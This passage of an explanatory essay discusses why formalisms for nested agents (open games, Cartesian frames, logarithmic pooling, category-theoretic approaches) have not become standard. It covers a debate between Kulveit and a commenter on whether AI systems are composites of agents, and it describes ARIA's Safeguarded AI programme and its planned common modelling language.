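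The formalisms for nested agents often restate known results. Bayesian open games reproduce Harsanyi's theory of private information, and categorical cybernetics reproduces standard learning algorithms. This can't fully explain why no formalism has become a standard, because a good general theory should recover older results. Nash equilibrium includes Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 solution for two competing producers, but economists could also apply it to problems Cournot never considered. The new theorems about nested agents, such as those on subagents and pooling, mostly answer questions that arose within their own formalisms.

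### Different purposes and the cost of learning

The researchers also had different goals. The open-games group wanted to model economic institutions piece by piece, Garrabrant wanted to describe agents that are part of their world, and Smithe wanted to explain how inferences combine. The subject has no shared name either. Readers of Kulveit's dialogue considered "hierarchical agency", "multi-scale alignment" and "compositional agency" as labels for such posts. Ngo prefers "coalitional". He points out that a theory with three layers doing three different jobs is hierarchical without being scale-free.

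Some of the founders then moved on to other work. Garrabrant turned to factored sets, and Capucci co-wrote a 2026 paper on Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. This helps explain why some gaps in their theories remain. But anyone can extend a published theory, and a formalism that solved a pressing problem would probably attract others to finish it.

Category theory is an obstacle for newcomers. Even Atkey and colleagues, writing for readers comfortable with categories, began with a simpler version so as not to "hit the reader with the full profunctor framework". (A profunctor is a generalised relation between two categories.) An economist would have to learn category theory before finding out whether it helps with economics.

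The formalisms that avoid category theory haven't become standard either. Logarithmic pooling needs only multiplication, powers and rescaling, and coalitional agency has hardly any formal definitions to learn. If difficulty were the main problem, we would expect both to have spread much further than open games. People also learn difficult mathematics when it is useful to them, as physicists do.

### The lack of a deciding problem

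The explanation that best fits all the cases is that researchers have no agreed problem that forces them to choose a formalism. Even the budget game doesn't force a choice, although different methods give different results for it. Open games select HH, a single controller that receives the total payoff selects SS, and free-energy equilibria and logarithmic pooling give probabilities.

These answers are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about who controls the choices and how the departments decide, and each could be right about some firm.

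To decide between the formalisms, researchers could apply each one to the same system and check its predictions. For example, they could let two AI agents divide a computing budget under several payoff tables and record their choices. They would then use each formalism to predict what the pair does when a new fine is introduced. If one formalism consistently gave better predictions than ordinary game theory applied to the two agents, people who study such systems would have a reason to adopt it.

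Kulveit's own goal is harder to turn into a test. His "Holy grail" is a theory that can express kindness, such as a superagent being kind to its subagents, or a fair way for their values to change. He applies this to the human mind, where some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. He would rather have his desires trust the whole and cooperate. People can recognise the difference, but nobody has yet defined kindness precisely enough to show that a formalism gets it wrong.

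### Are the parts really agents?

A commenter on Kulveit's dialogue doubted that AI safety needs such a theory. The commenter suggested that even if advanced AI systems contained subagents, the key question would still be whether the agent at the top has the right goals.

Kulveit answered that he expects the first artificial general intelligence to be reasonably modelled as a composite, just as a human mind can be. He added that the superagent needn't be the most powerful agent. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency, but much less than its student members. So making the superagent's goals safe might not make its members safe.

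The commenter replied that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. In the commenter's view, the idea has been more popular with computer scientists than neuroscientists since Minsky, and isn't very useful. The commenter expects the first general AI systems to be built around foundation models (large models trained on broad data), with components that have different abilities and tendencies but aren't much like agents.

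This is a reasonable objection to theories of the mind and of neural networks. A part that stores memories or checks grammar may be easier to understand from the design stance than as something with beliefs and desires. Neither side gave evidence that would settle the matter. Dennett's test suggests that such evidence would be a prediction we can make by treating the parts as agents but not from a description of their functions.

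The objection is weaker against theories of collectives. A firm's departments consist of people, and a team of AI systems may contain several that already pursue goals. We can ask how these groups behave without dividing a mind into agents.

Kulveit also defended the use of mathematics by comparing two ways to specify a training goal. One gives a formula for the divergence between two distributions, and the other tells a language model to adjust itself so that what it reads is less surprising. The second depends on how the model interprets "surprising", and he thinks heavy training on it could produce a model that follows a distorted meaning. He wants a mathematical account of how values should change because he expects it to hold up better as systems become more capable. His argument supports precise definitions, which several formalisms could provide.

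The commenter pointed out that economics, politics and psychology already use mathematics for particular parts of a system without having a single theory of the whole. The same approach seems workable here. People could use open games to design a system of fines, Cartesian frames to work out which outcomes a department can force, and a market to combine forecasts.

Specialised formalisms are enough for separate questions, but a common framework would help when one problem needs several of them. Suppose head office wants to know whether a fine will still work after the departments learn from each other's forecasts. An open game can model the fine and a market can model the forecasts, but someone has to connect the two models by hand, and no existing theorem guarantees that the connection preserves the properties proved separately for each.

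### ARIA's common modelling language

The largest funded attempt at a common framework is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and covers applications as well as the framework. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through systems that check its actions. Ammann explains why the plan changed in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. International agreement on such checks also became less likely, so the programme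 now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The part of the programme closest to our subject is a "common substrate" for modelling. Engineers use different mathematical languages for different systems, such as differential equations for physical motion and Petri nets for processes that wait for one another. Ammann argues that choosing any one of them would limit what the programme could model. The researchers want a language in which people can express, combine and refine these specialised languages. This is a compromise between one formalism for everything and many that don't connect.

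The programme hopes to do this with category theory, because circuits, Petri nets and string diagrams all show objects related by rules. The language must handle discrete and continuous systems, chance, and uncertainty that nobody can assign exact probabilities to. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data and the SQL database software that grew from it. If the comparison holds, people might adopt the language because they need the tools, even if few learn the theory behind it.

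The thesis often mentions AI agents, but mainly as users of the language. Large numbers of them would write models and proofs, which a small trusted checker would verify. The systems to be modelled include operating systems, medical devices, power grids, supply chains and epidemics. Macroeconomic models come closest to a society of agents, but the thesis doesn't propose a general way to represent beliefs, goals or superagents.

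One reader of Kulveit's dialogue suggested that the programme would eventually have to deal with hierarchical agency. An agent that acts among others needs a model of the world that includes itself and them, so a compositional language for world models should include agents too. The reader acknowledged that the work was not yet addressing this.

The language might be able to express some of what we need, because its specifications can include counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. One such question is whether either department would have gained by switching, which is the test for a Nash equilibrium. That would let the language describe the budget game, but it still wouldn't determine what the firm wants.

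Conflicts between people appear elsewhere in the programme. Someone has to decide which risks are acceptable in a power grid or a medical device, and those affected will disagree. Ammann wants to use social choice and bargaining theory to combine their preferences into a safety specification, even when those preferences are only partly known. This is the change of type that Kulveit objected to, since the people have beliefs and goals but the specification they agree on does not.
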